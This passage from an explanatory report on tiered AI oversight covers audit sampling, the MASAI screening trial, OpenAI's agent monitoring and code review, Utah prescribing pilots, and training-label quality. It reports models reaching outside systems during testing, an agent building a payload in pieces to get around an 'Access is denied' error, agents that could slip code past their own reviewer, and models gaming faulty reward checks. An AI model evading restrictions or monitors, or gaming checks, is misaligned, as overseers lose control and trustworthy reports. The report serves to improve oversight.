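where the sum runs over the reviewed outputs. An output appears in the sample with probability π_i and then contributes y_i/π_i, so on average it contributes exactly y_i. This inverse-probability weighting, like the weighting of training cases described earlier, works only if every output has some chance of selection. If the company never audits a category because it seems safe, no weighting can reveal the harm there.

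The estimate is right on average, but any single estimate may be far off. If the company selects each output independently,

variance = Σ y_i²·(1 − π_i) / π_i,

where this sum runs over all the outputs. The harm is squared, so a few very harmful outputs can account for nearly all of the variance. An output that does $1 million of harm and has a 1% chance of selection is missing from the estimate 99 times in 100, and counts as $100 million the other time.

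Suppose the 10,000 outputs contain one deletion that does $1 million of harm and 200 other outputs that do $1,000 each, for a total of $1.2 million. If the company spread its 149 reviews evenly over all the outputs, the standard deviation of its estimate would be about $8.1 million, which makes the estimate nearly useless. With the unequal rates above, the standard deviation would be about $1 million. Reviewing all 100 deletions and 49 of the other outputs would reduce it to about $200,000.

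But those gains depend on knowing where the severe harm is. If one of the 9,900 supposedly minor outputs also did $1 million of harm, the standard deviation would rise to about $10 million, even with the first set of unequal rates. The company can limit this problem by setting a minimum sampling rate for every kind of output, but that leaves fewer reviews for the kinds it considers dangerous.

Heavy tails also make extra reviews less useful. Halving the error in an estimate of average harm normally takes four times as many reviews. If harm has a tail exponent of 1.5 and every output is equally likely to be selected, it takes about eight times as many. With an exponent of 1 or less, the company would do better to use its audits to estimate how often serious harm gets through than to estimate the total harm.

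The best outputs to audit differ somewhat from the best ones to review for prevention. If p is the check's estimate of the chance that an output is harmful and s is the output's stakes, the expected harm prevented by a review is proportional to p·s. But when all reviews take the same effort, the sampling rates that minimize the variance of the estimate of total harm are proportional to s·√p. If two outputs have the same stakes but one has a p 10,000 times lower, it should be audited only 100 times less often. Outputs that the check rates as very unlikely to be harmful should therefore make up a larger share of audits than of ordinary reviews.

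### Comparing different checkers

Running a second check on cleared outputs costs much less than expert review. For $1,000 a day, the company could have the stronger model examine 10,000 of the outputs that the automated check cleared, and have experts look at some of the disagreements. This would reveal many of the automated check's weaknesses, but it would miss dangerous outputs that both checks clear.

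Ecologists use capture–recapture to estimate how many animals they haven't seen, and a company could use it to estimate how many harmful outputs its checks have missed. Suppose one check finds 90 harmful outputs, another finds 80, and 72 are on both lists. The second check found 80% of the outputs on the first list. If the two checks are independent, the second should also have found about 80% of all the harmful outputs, so the estimated total is 100. Together the checks found 98, so about two seem to be missing.

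Now suppose there are 50 more harmful outputs that neither check can recognize. Both lists stay the same, so the estimate is still 100. This method therefore underestimates the number of harmful outputs when the checks share blind spots, and the findings of Kim and Goel suggest that two language models often will.

People may be a better source of disagreement than a second model, since in the study by Shi and colleagues, people's errors correlated less with a model's errors than two models' errors did with each other. Giving the second check different information, such as a record of what a command actually changed, may also help it catch errors that the first could not detect.

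### Waiting for reports and searching old outputs

Reports of harm can reveal failures that no one thought to test for, and collecting them takes no effort from the overseer. But they arrive only if someone notices the harm, traces it to the AI system and complains. They also come after the damage, and the number of reports is a poor measure of the number of failures.

A report can still be a good reason to search old records. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 security test runs after OpenAI disclosed that its models had accessed another company's systems during testing. The review found three of the four incidents described above. It missed some relevant records, however, and Anthropic found the fourth incident in August, about seven months after it happened.

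The company then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, or records of what its models had done. A first scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million transcripts, about 2%, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe. Even if those four were typical, finding all of them would show with 95% confidence only that the search misses less than about 53% of such incidents. The search was also a cascade, so Claude could not catch any incident that the first scan missed.

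Reviewing past transcripts can also uncover weaknesses before they cause serious harm. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes running automated monitors over transcripts of recent tests. The monitors found several misconfigurations that models had used, though none had led to a compromise of outside systems.

The invented company could afford a similar search. It would have 36.5 million outputs in a year's archive. Running an improved automated check on all of them would cost $36,500, and having the stronger model review the 2% with the highest scores would cost another $73,000. The company could repeat the search whenever it got a better model, and have that model also review a random sample of the other 98% to find out what the automated check was missing.

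A newer monitor won't necessarily catch what an older one missed. Anthropic tried its new monitors on the three incidents it had studied in depth. One type, which reads a model's reasoning after the fact, would have missed the incident that worried the company most, though the new live monitors caught the behaviour reliably. If models' mistakes continue to become more similar as the models become more capable, a new model may also clear some of the same outputs as an older one, for the same reasons.

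## How has tiered review performed in real use?

The best-controlled test of tiered review comes from breast screening. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every screening mammogram, although they detect cancer in only about one woman in 200. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to either standard double reading or a system in which an AI risk score determined whether one or two radiologists read the images.

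### One radiologist or two

The AI system scored each examination from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read examinations that scored 10, and one read the rest. The software failed to score 0.7% of examinations, which got the standard double reading. Radiologists could see the score. For scores of 8 or more, they could also display marks on suspicious areas after a first look without them. They always made the final decision and could refer difficult cases to a meeting of two radiologists.

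The first four rows below come from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025), and the last row comes from Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers detected at screening | 338 | 262 |
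| Women recalled who did not have cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers that surfaced after a clear screening | 82 | 93 |

The AI-supported system detected 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings. The trial shows that a second expert reading adds little for most cases, provided that the score correctly identifies the cases that need one. Because a radiologist still read every examination, the trial doesn't show that an AI system can safely clear cases alone.

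The score separated the cases very well. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues) analysed the first 80,000 women. In the AI group, the 7% of examinations that scored 10 contained 208 of the 244 detected cancers. In the three quarters that scored 1 to 7, radiologists detected one cancer per 5,000 examinations.

Those figures make the score look better than it is, because they leave out cancers that nobody detected. *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway* applied an AI score to old mammograms from women whose later diagnoses were known. Of the cancers that radiologists had detected at screening, 92.7% had the top score. Of those that surfaced between screenings, only 40.0% had the top score, and 7.5% had the lowest. An overseer who tests a cheap check only on bad outputs that reviewers have already caught will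 likewise overestimate how well it works.

Showing radiologists the scores may help explain why fewer readings led to more detected cancers. The researchers did this partly to counter the low-prevalence effect, expecting readers to miss less when they knew a case was high-risk and to raise fewer false alarms when they knew it was low-risk. The radiologists didn't simply follow the score. They were told to recall women with the highest 1% of scores unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, but in the first analysis they recalled only 189 of the 490 women in this group, and 136 of those recalled had cancer. Lång and colleagues warn that over-reliance could still develop over time. The trial tested the scores, the marks and the allocation of readers together, so it can't show how much each contributed.

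### Cancers that surface between screenings

Interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one is due, give a much better indication of how many cancers the radiologists missed than a count of detected cancers, which can't show misses. Doctors usually find interval cancers because the woman develops symptoms, regardless of how the AI system or the radiologists rated her mammogram, and researchers can trace each one back to the original examination.

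The trial mainly tested whether AI-supported reading led to over 20% more interval cancers than double reading. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without. The ratio was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), so AI-supported reading stayed within the 20% limit. Lund University describes the result as 12% fewer interval cancers, which matches the counts, but the difference of 11 cancers could easily be due to chance.

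Knowing the interval cancers also makes it possible to estimate the share of cancers that screening caught:

AI-supported reading: 338 / (338 + 82) = 80.5%

standard double reading: 262 / (262 + 93) = 73.8%

Most of this improvement comes from the 76 extra cancers detected. If all of those had been about to cause symptoms, interval cancers should have fallen by about 76 instead of 11. Many of them would therefore probably have been found at the next screening anyway, or would never have caused harm. Earlier detection could still save lives, but as *Augmentation or erosion?* points out, the trial didn't measure deaths or overdiagnosis.

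The number of interval cancers is an imperfect measure of how many cancers screening missed. Lång and colleagues cite studies in which only 20–30% of interval cancers showed highly suspicious signs on the previous mammogram, and some of the others may have grown since. A slow-growing cancer that radiologists miss may also not be found until the next screening, in which case it isn't counted as an interval cancer. But these problems affect both groups, so the comparison between them is fair.

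Results from routine screening are similar, though they don't come from randomized trials. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that detection in Denmark rose from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per 1,000 screenings while radiologists' workload fell by a third. In a German study of 463,094 women, detection was 6.7 per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without. These figures again count only detected cancers, so they don't show whether the number of missed cancers changed.

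Most AI oversight has no equivalent of interval cancers, which are diagnosed between a clear screening and the next one and can reveal what the screening missed. People notice a deleted database, but they may not notice a leaked file or a slightly wrong research conclusion. Even when harm appears, often nobody can tell which output caused it.

A company could still run a trial like MASAI by randomly assigning outputs to two review systems and tracing later harm back to individual outputs. MASAI's comparison of misses relied on 175 interval cancers. The invented company in the budget example missed seven harmful outputs a day, so it would have as many misses in 25 days. But if only one miss in ten came to light, it would need 250 days to find that many, and by then it might have replaced the models. MASAI had the same problem, since its final report appeared almost five years after the first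 woman enrolled. The researchers planned to store the mammograms with their outcomes so that they could test newer software on them. A company could do the same with old outputs whose consequences it knows.

### Monitoring OpenAI's coding agents

OpenAI's monitoring of its own coding agents covers far more cases than MASAI but provides much weaker evidence about misses. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) describes how GPT-5.4 Thinking reviews each session within 30 minutes of its end. It reads the whole conversation, including the agent's reasoning and tool use, assigns a severity level and sends suspicious cases to people. Unlike Claude Code's auto mode, which checks an action before it runs, this system can only limit damage afterwards.

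In five months, the monitor examined tens of millions of sessions. About 1,000 triggered moderate-severity alerts, many because staff were testing the system. No real session triggered the highest-level alert, which covers behaviour such as coherent scheming, where a model pursues its own hidden aims.

If there were 20 million sessions, about one in 20,000 triggered a moderate alert, or roughly seven a day. That is few enough for people to investigate each one properly. The alerts were also useful. In one case, an agent that got an "Access is denied" error tried several ways around the restriction. It built a payload in pieces so that no single step looked dangerous, which a check that judges one action at a time could easily miss. OpenAI found that its own instructions had encouraged this behaviour. Rewriting them made similar incidents less common but didn't eliminate them.

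The monitor also flagged every case that employees had reported separately. This is good evidence that it catches failures obvious enough for a user to notice, but it is weak evidence about incidents that both employees and the monitor missed.

The lack of alerts at the highest level is also hard to interpret, because the rule of three gives a useful limit only if the monitor would recognize behaviour that serious. OpenAI says it can't yet confidently measure the false negative rate on real traffic. Its latest monitor did perfectly on a test in which an agent tried to sabotage code, but the company acknowledges that this test was easier than real use in several ways. Deliberate tests could estimate the miss rate for the kinds of behaviour they cover, as long as OpenAI also counts the tests that raise no alert.

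Less than 0.1% of traffic, mainly from unusual or local setups, goes unmonitored. Out of 20 million sessions, that could be almost 20,000, many times the number that triggered moderate alerts. Because these setups are unusual, problems may be more or less common in them than elsewhere.

### Reviewing code with the model that wrote it

OpenAI also has a model review every code change in its internal repositories. Trębacz (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, reports that more than 80% of developers' reactions to the model's comments were positive.

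The reviewer doesn't report everything it suspects. Trębacz's rule is that a comment should save more, by preventing a fault, than it costs in time spent checking it and in damage if it is wrong. If p is the chance that the comment is right, the reviewer should make it when

p·(cost of the fault) > cost of checking + (1 − p)·(cost of acting on a wrong comment).

If checking a comment costs $20 and acting on a wrong one costs another $50, a comment with a 60% chance of being right has an expected cost of $40. It is worth making about a $500 fault, where the expected benefit is $300, but not about a $20 fault, where the expected benefit is $12.

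Positive reactions reflect how often the reviewer is right when it comments, but they don't measure how many faults it misses. A reviewer that reported one obvious bug a year and made no other comments could get perfect ratings.

The ratings can also be wrong. OpenAI hired experienced software engineers to evaluate the comments, but the engineers found it hard to judge comments on code they didn't maintain. Several times, Trębacz dismissed a comment on her own code, then found after an hour of investigation that the reviewer was right.

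OpenAI therefore also tracks how often developers change their code in response to a comment and how many issues remain after the review. The second measure comes closer to counting what the review missed, but it can include only issues that someone eventually finds.

Trębacz has already seen some developers treat the model's approval as proof that code is safe to deploy, though she says this isn't yet a prominent problem. This trust would matter most for flaws the reviewer can't detect. The reviewer and the coding agent are part of the same model, Codex, and Trębacz warns that the agent could write code that gets past the reviewer by default. Positive reactions to the reviewer's comments wouldn't reveal this, because developers can't react to a comment the reviewer never made.

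### Escalating because the risk is high

Most of the tiered systems described so far pass a case up when a check's result is uncertain or suggests a problem. In *Tiered Agentic Oversight*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025) built TAO, a healthcare system that can also pass a case up because a mistake would be serious. Its AI agents play roles such as nurse, physician and specialist in three tiers. Each agent rates a case's risk from low to critical, states its confidence in that rating and says whether the case should go up. A single agent can start an escalation, but the tier above can refuse it and return the case with feedback.

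TAO often requested human review when its agents were highly confident. When their confidence was above 0.90, most of these requests concerned cases they had rated as high or critical risk. The confidence score applies to the risk rating, and high confidence that a case is dangerous is a good reason to involve a person. A router that escalated only low-confidence cases would have kept many of these cases from a human and the deletion command from an expert.

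TAO relies on its agents to recognize danger. If they rate a dangerous case as low-risk, neither their confidence nor the risk rating will escalate it to a higher tier. Perhaps for this reason, removing the lowest tier reduced safety scores more than removing any other, and TAO did better with stronger models in the early tiers. These results count against always putting the cheapest check first.

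TAO beat the other methods on four of five healthcare safety benchmarks. In a separate study, feedback from clinicians raised its accuracy in medical triage (deciding how urgently patients need care) from 40% to 60%. Both results come from prepared cases rather than a deployment with patients, so they don't show how many requests clinicians would receive in a working hospital or how well they would handle them.

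### Utah's prescribing pilots

On October 5, 2026, Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in Utah in which an AI system prescribes acne treatments. Here the amount of human review depends mainly on how many patients the system has already treated. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) describes the stages:

| Stage | Review by physicians |
|---|---|
| First 100 patients | Two physicians independently approve every prescription before the patient gets it |
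| Up to 500 patients | One physician reviews every case after the AI has prescribed, at least weekly |
| After that | A physician reviews a 10% sample each month, plus every case with an escalation or a side effect |

The first stage must last at least four weeks and the second at least eight, so the third can't begin before December 28. To move on, Nolla needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state.

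Some cases go to a person at every stage. Sunil (2026), in *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*, reports that the company refers severe or complex acne to a human doctor. According to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, clinicians also handle non-topical medications and patients whose treatment isn't working. Restricting the AI to topical drugs for mild and moderate acne limits the harm a wrong prescription can do, which probably protects patients more than the later sampling does.

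The safety targets are weaker than they sound. If physicians agree with the AI on 95 of the first 100 cases, the true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from 89% to 98%. Even if 500 patients had no serious adverse events, the true rate could plausibly be one in 167. Agreement also can't reveal errors that the AI and the physicians share, such as missing a condition that doesn't show up in the photographs. But Nolla tested more than 10,000 cases beforehand, so the pilot isn't the only evidence.

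The monthly sample may be small. If Nolla issued 1,000 prescriptions a month, physicians would sample 100, and a fault in one prescription in every 100 would have a 63% chance of appearing in a month's sample.

Patients may reveal some of the remaining errors at their weekly check-ins. A failed treatment or a side effect leads to human review, much as symptoms reveal a cancer between screenings. Errors affecting patients who stop using the app could still go uncounted. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) bars Nolla from disclaiming legal liability for harm from the AI's outputs, which gives the company a financial reason to find errors it has missed.

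An earlier Utah pilot, with the company Doctronic, follows the same plan for renewing existing prescriptions. Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* reports that physicians review the first 250 patients' cases in real time and the next 1,000 retrospectively. Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) responds to a letter in which 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board urged the state to suspend the pilot. The state refused because physicians were still approving every renewal. This reasonably defends the first stage, but the board was worried about the AI acting without such approval. Whether the state can resolve that concern depends on the evidence it requires before it loosens the review.

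### Comparing the cases

| Case | What triggers escalation | Share escalated | Who decides last | Are misses measured? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MASAI | Top AI risk score | 7.2% got a second radiologist | Radiologists | Yes, through interval cancers |
| OpenAI's agent monitoring | The monitor finds suspicious behaviour | About 1,000 moderate alerts in tens of millions of sessions | Staff, after the session | Only against employees' reports and deliberate tests |
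| OpenAI's code review | The model finds an issue worth raising | The model reviews every change and sends its comments to developers | Developers | Partly, through issues that persist |
| TAO | An agent or a whole tier asks for review, often because of high risk | No live cases | An AI agent, with clinicians' input on some cases | On benchmarks, but not on patients |
| Utah acne pilot | Stage of the pilot, severe or complex acne, failed treatment or side effects | All cases up to 500 patients, then 10% a month plus escalations | Physicians for the first 100 patients, then the AI unless a case is escalated | Partly, through check-ins and sampling |

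Only MASAI randomly assigned real cases to tiered review or the usual alternative. Without such a comparison, Utah could learn that few of Nolla's patients had side effects, but not whether a dermatologist's patients would have had fewer. The state could find out by randomly assigning patients to the AI or a dermatologist and giving both groups the same weekly check-ins. If 5% of dermatologists' patients normally had a bad outcome, detecting an increase to 10% would take about 430 patients in each group. That total of about 860 is less than twice the number of patients the pilot's first two stages will include.

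## Should training labels be divided the same way?

Developers also use verdicts on outputs as labels to train models. A label can change how a model behaves on every similar case, while a review affects only one output. Suppose an agent makes the same mistake 1,000 times a day, doing $10 of harm each time. Paying an expert $50 to catch it once would cost more than it saves. But if 100 expert labels at the same price taught the model to stop making the mistake, they would cost $5,000 and prevent $10,000 of harm a day.

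If a cheap check approves a bad output, the damage normally ends with that output. But if the approval is used as a training label, the model learns to produce more outputs like that one.

### Which labelling errors a model learns

Random errors can do surprisingly little damage. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, describes an experiment in which Qwen2.5-7B trained on mathematics with the reward reversed on 40% of questions. It still scored 72.0% on a test, compared with 75.9% when all the rewards were correct. If a check approves a share f of wrong answers and rejects a share r of right ones, a right answer earns on average 1 − f − r more reward than a wrong one. With 40% of rewards reversed, this difference is small, at 0.2, but it still favors right answers. Tolerance varies, though, and Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with only 30% reversed.

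A model can learn to exploit a check's errors if they follow a pattern. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained small models to add and subtract decimal numbers, using a check that approved any answer containing a chosen word. Gupta and Joshi give the final accuracy as 85.6% with a correct check, 64.3% when the word was "Certainly" and 0.6% when it was "python". The model could start with "Certainly" and then solve the problem normally. To include "python", it learned to write code that it couldn't run, followed by an arbitrary number.

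The check's initial error rate was a poor predictor of how well the models turned out. In another test, the check approved wrong answers close to the right one, and accuracy levelled off too early. When the check approved such wrong answers only if they were on one side of the right one, it made fewer errors at first, but the models ended up worse.

Egashira and colleagues also tried replacing the faulty check with a correct one at regular intervals. Where accuracy had levelled off, using the correct check in one training step out of ten mostly solved the problem. Where accuracy had collapsed, they needed it every second step. A full run had 500 steps of 256 answers each, so if experts did the correct checks at $50 per answer, they would cost $640,000 in the milder case and $3.2 million in the worse one. Finding a cheap check without such a flaw would be a much better investment.

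These errors were artificial, but real checks have similar ones. Gupta and Joshi describe a model trained with an AI judge that tended to approve generic opening phrases. After training, 94% of the model's outputs were just "Thought Process:".

Cheap labels can also be much worse on hard cases than on easy ones. In one study in the survey, an AI check rejected 49.0% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems, but 0.6% of correct answers to the easiest quarter. Training on its labels would often penalize a model for solving a hard problem.

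Rising rewards don't show that the labels are good. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) trained a model using its own wrong answers as labels. Its average reward was 149% higher than with correct labels, because it could easily produce those answers again. According to Gupta and Joshi, this training lowered the model's score on a mathematics test by nine points.

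### Many cheap labels or a few good ones

Buying more labels reduces random error but leaves any shared bias in place. If N labels have a bias b and independent random errors with standard deviation σ, then for an estimate based on their average,

mean squared error = b² + σ²/N.

Suppose a company wants to know how often users prefer a new style of answer, and the true figure is 50%. If it uses a model whose labels cost $0.10 each and overstate the figure by five percentage points, a million labels will cost $100,000 and the estimate will still be five points too high. A hundred unbiased expert labels will typically give an estimate about as close for $5,000.

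Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, measured this trade-off in training. Like Shlegeris, they treat oversight as a problem of cost. Their cheap labels came from a small model, Qwen-1.5 0.5B, and their good labels were the correct answers from standard datasets of yes-or-no questions. They assumed a good label costs $1 and a cheap one $0.10. They trained Llama-3 8B on the cheap labels first, then on the good ones. The table shows the best mix they found at each budget.

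| Budget | Share of labels that were cheap | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| $17 | All | 60% |
| $65 | All | 70% |
| $257 | 90% | 77% |
| $1,025 | 30% | 82% |
| $4,097 | None | 87% |

With very little money, it is best to buy cheap labels, because the model needs enough examples to learn what the task is. Once it has learned what it can from them, good labels become the better purchase. When the company can afford enough good labels to train on those alone, it no longer needs cheap ones. In the middle row, 90% of the labels are cheap, but they take only about half the money. At $50 per good label and $5 per cheap one, that row would require a budget of about $12,850.

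Mallen and Belrose also tried the training equivalent of deferral. They trained the model on cheap labels first, then bought good labels for the cases it was least sure about. With a budget of $257, this raised accuracy from 77% to 79%, a difference about as large as the variation between runs. It made no difference at the two higher budgets. Adding two examples to every prompt helped more, raising accuracy from 70% to 75% at $65.

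The models are now old, and the experiments didn't test how to reach accuracy above 99%. Mallen and Belrose say that good labels might matter more at that level, because they settle borderline cases, or might matter less, if the model already represents the task well. An overseer looking for rare harm would need to know which of these is true.

### Sending the right comparisons to people

Targeting worked much better in a later study of preference labels, which record a labeller's choice between two responses. Developers use these labels to train a reward model, which scores responses in place of the labeller during further training.

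Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, had GPT-4o label every comparison and trained a reward model on those labels. They treated a label as doubtful if the reward model scored GPT-4o's preferred response below the other one, or only slightly above it. They reversed the labels that the reward model contradicted most strongly and had people label some of the other doubtful comparisons. In the next round of training, they left out many of the remaining doubtful labels and counted each human label several times. They repeated the process with the new reward model.

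Humans labeled 6% of the comparisons between chatbot responses and 7% of those between summaries of Reddit posts. With these labels, the reward model reached 89.6% accuracy on the chatbot responses, up from GPT-4o's 74.7%, and 88.0% on the summaries, up from 78.8%. The researchers then used the improved labels to train a language model, and measured how often its responses beat the ones it gave before this training.

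| Who labelled the comparisons | Win rate, chatbot responses | Win rate, summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, with people labelling a random 6–7% | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o, with people labelling a targeted 6–7% | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| People only | 55.7% | 60.2% |

Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues attribute the lead over all-human labels to having removed noisy labels. An AI model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, chose the winners, so the table is weak evidence that people would also prefer the targeted version. The advantage over random selection is more convincing because both methods used the same number of human labels.

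Besides choosing the right comparisons, the researchers removed doubtful labels and gave human ones extra weight. Accuracy on the chatbot comparisons reached 87.7% with both of these steps, but rose only from 75.0% to 75.8% over five rounds with neither. A few thousand corrections apparently have little effect if the model also trains on a much larger number of uncorrected mistakes.

This targeting detects labels that don't fit the pattern of the others, so it could easily miss a consistent bias. If GPT-4o always chose the longer answer, the reward model would learn to do the same, and those labels wouldn't stand out. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues do have people check some confident labels, but these checks cover less than 0.1% of the data. In a set of 100,000 comparisons, that is at most 100 checks, which would have about a 90% chance of missing a fault that affects one confident label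 in 1,000.

Human labels can also directly improve cheap AI labels. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), an AI labeled comparisons using human guidance and retrieved examples. These labels agreed with a human-verified set more often than labels from the AI alone or people alone.

A company also has to decide what to ask people. *Labels or Preferences?* (Dong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) divides a budget between asking for the correct answer and asking which of two AI answers is better. Its method learns which division gives the estimate with the lowest variance.

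### Training only on easy cases

A developer could instead train only on easy cases, where labels are cheap and reliable, and rely on the model to apply what it learns to hard ones. This is called easy-to-hard generalization. It would be especially useful where experts can't judge the hard cases at all.

*Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) summarizes encouraging early results from two 2024 papers. Hase and colleagues found that models trained on easy data did almost as well on hard questions as models trained on hard data. Sun and colleagues found that training only on easy tasks could even beat training on all tasks.

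Kordi and colleagues' own results were much worse. They used the results of thousands of language models to rank the questions in six benchmarks by difficulty, divided each benchmark into ten equal groups, and trained models on one group at a time. Training helped most on groups of similar difficulty and helped less as the gap widened. On MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions, a model trained on the easiest group did well on neighbouring groups, but its performance fell quickly in the harder half. When the gap was large, training sometimes left models worse than before.

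Part of the disagreement is about what "easy" means. Kordi and colleagues found that human measures of difficulty, such as school grade, had little relation to what was difficult for models, so they argue that earlier "hard" sets contained many questions that were easy for models. But an overseer chooses easy cases because people can label them reliably, so human difficulty matters more here. Some of those cases will also be hard for the model, so training on easy cases may be more useful than Kordi and colleagues' results suggest.

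The training method matters too. Kordi and colleagues used ordinary fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce given answers. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) tested several methods on planning and similar problems. Training on easy problems improved results on hard ones with every method except ordinary fine-tuning.

Clear instructions can help a model apply a skill to harder cases. In *MetaLint* (2025), models trained to find violations of easily checked coding rules got better at finding violations of harder ones. A model trained on the same 50,000 examples, but with each rule replaced by a general request to find problems, scored zero on the hard rules under strict scoring. The models had apparently learned to apply written rules, so this approach would help less with harm that nobody can describe in advance.

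Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) ran a test closer to oversight in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. They trained a probe only on statements about which of two numbers is larger, then used it to tell malicious computer commands from safe ones. With Llama 3.1 70B, the probe's AUROC was 0.87. Methods that learned from unlabelled commands, at least 99% of them safe, never exceeded 0.75. Easy labels therefore have an advantage when bad outputs are rare, because the probe doesn't need examples of them. But with the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, the same method scored only 0.67.

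Most of the probes and other methods lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy when a prompt mentioned that someone agreed with one of two solutions to a mathematics problem. The methods' confidence scores were also about as high for political opinions, which have no correct answer, as for mathematics. A router that used these scores would therefore keep many cases that it should send on for further review.

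Some developers have gone further and used no human labels. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet and trained this way matched one trained with human labels on average, but did worse on mathematics and code. Canavan and colleagues warn that such methods can fail without anyone noticing, because people use them where they have no correct answers to check against. A company that trains on easy cases therefore still needs some trustworthy labels on hard ones, if only to test the result.

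Even when hard labels are scarce, a mix of difficulties seems better than either extreme. *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026) compared very easy, very hard and varied mathematics problems for training a model to imitate a stronger one, and the varied set generally gave the best results.

### When experts label only the deferred cases

A company with tiered review already has expert labels for the cases that its checks deferred. It can train on them without paying for more labels, but those cases are an unrepresentative sample. *Too Much of the Same* (2026) tested several deferral methods on medical images in which the rarer class made up 3.21% of the training data. All of them sent experts a disproportionate share of that class.

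Suppose the company's checks defer 1,000 of 10,000 outputs to experts, who find that 300 are bad. The experts also review a random 90 of the other 9,000 and find one bad output. In the combined labels, 301 of 1,090 outputs are bad, or 28%. But each of the 90 random cases represents 100 outputs, so the best estimate for all 10,000 is 300 plus 100 bad outputs, or 4%. Bad outputs are therefore about seven times as common in the raw labels as in the full set, and a check trained on those labels would probably flag far too many.

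Without the 90 random reviews, the company would have no expert labels for outputs that passed its checks. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that a model trained without such labels can only extrapolate to those cases. Using the system's own verdicts as labels could make this worse. *Designing Closed Human-in-the-loop Deferral Pipelines* (2022) describes how a biased deferral rule can send cases to biased experts, whose verdicts then become training labels for the next version of the system.

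The weights in this example are the inverse-probability weights used earlier for audits. They need a small change when the company chooses cases one at a time and updates its choices after each label. For the m-th of M labels from a pool of N cases, Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, use the weight

v = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) · (1/((N − m + 1)·q) − 1),

where q is the probability of choosing that case next. If every remaining case is equally likely to be chosen, the weight is 1. With 100 labels from 10,000 cases, a first case that was ten times as likely as average to be chosen gets a weight of about 0.11, and one that was a tenth as likely gets about 9.9. A company can give every case some chance of selection, as audits also require, by choosing at random a small fraction of the time and following its usual rule otherwise.

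Farquhar and colleagues found that these weights improve estimates of a model's error rate and help when training simple models, but can be useless or harmful when training neural networks. A simple model has to compromise between all its training cases, so an unrepresentative sample distorts its answers everywhere. A neural network can learn from unusual cases without changing its other answers much, and training on extra unusual cases sometimes helps. The company should use the weights whenever it measures error rates, but test whether they help before using them to train a large model.

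### Spending more on each label

The fewer labels a model needs, the more a company can spend on each. With $10,000, it could buy 10,000 labels at $1 each or ten at $1,000 each. At the higher price, several experts could spend hours on each case.

Larger models seem to need fewer labels. Mallen and Belrose found that on a set of exam questions, 256 or 1,024 good labels didn't reliably bring out Llama-3 8B's knowledge, but brought out most of Llama-3 70B's. GPT-4o-mini reached 92% accuracy with ten labels, the minimum that OpenAI's training service accepted, though its earlier training may have made these questions unusually easy for it. So few labels are enough only when the model already has the relevant knowledge and just has to learn which question to answer, so ten labels can't teach it, for example, a company's undocumented security rules.

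Better methods of collecting labels can also reduce the number needed. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, updated a 9-billion-parameter model as preference labels arrived, and used the reward model's uncertainty to choose which responses to compare. With fewer than 20,000 labels, they matched a standard method that used 200,000. A company could therefore pay ten times as much per label without spending more on labels in total. They expect, by extrapolation, that the gain would reach a factor of 1,000 with a million labels. An AI model simulated all the human feedback, so the gain with real people might be different.

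Needing fewer training labels doesn't reduce the number needed for testing. Certifying an error rate below 1% still takes at least 299 random cases with no errors. If each label costs $1,000, ten training labels cost $10,000 and the test costs $299,000. The company could use cheaper labels for the test, but mistakes in them would make a good model appear to fail, or would hide errors that the model and the labeller share.
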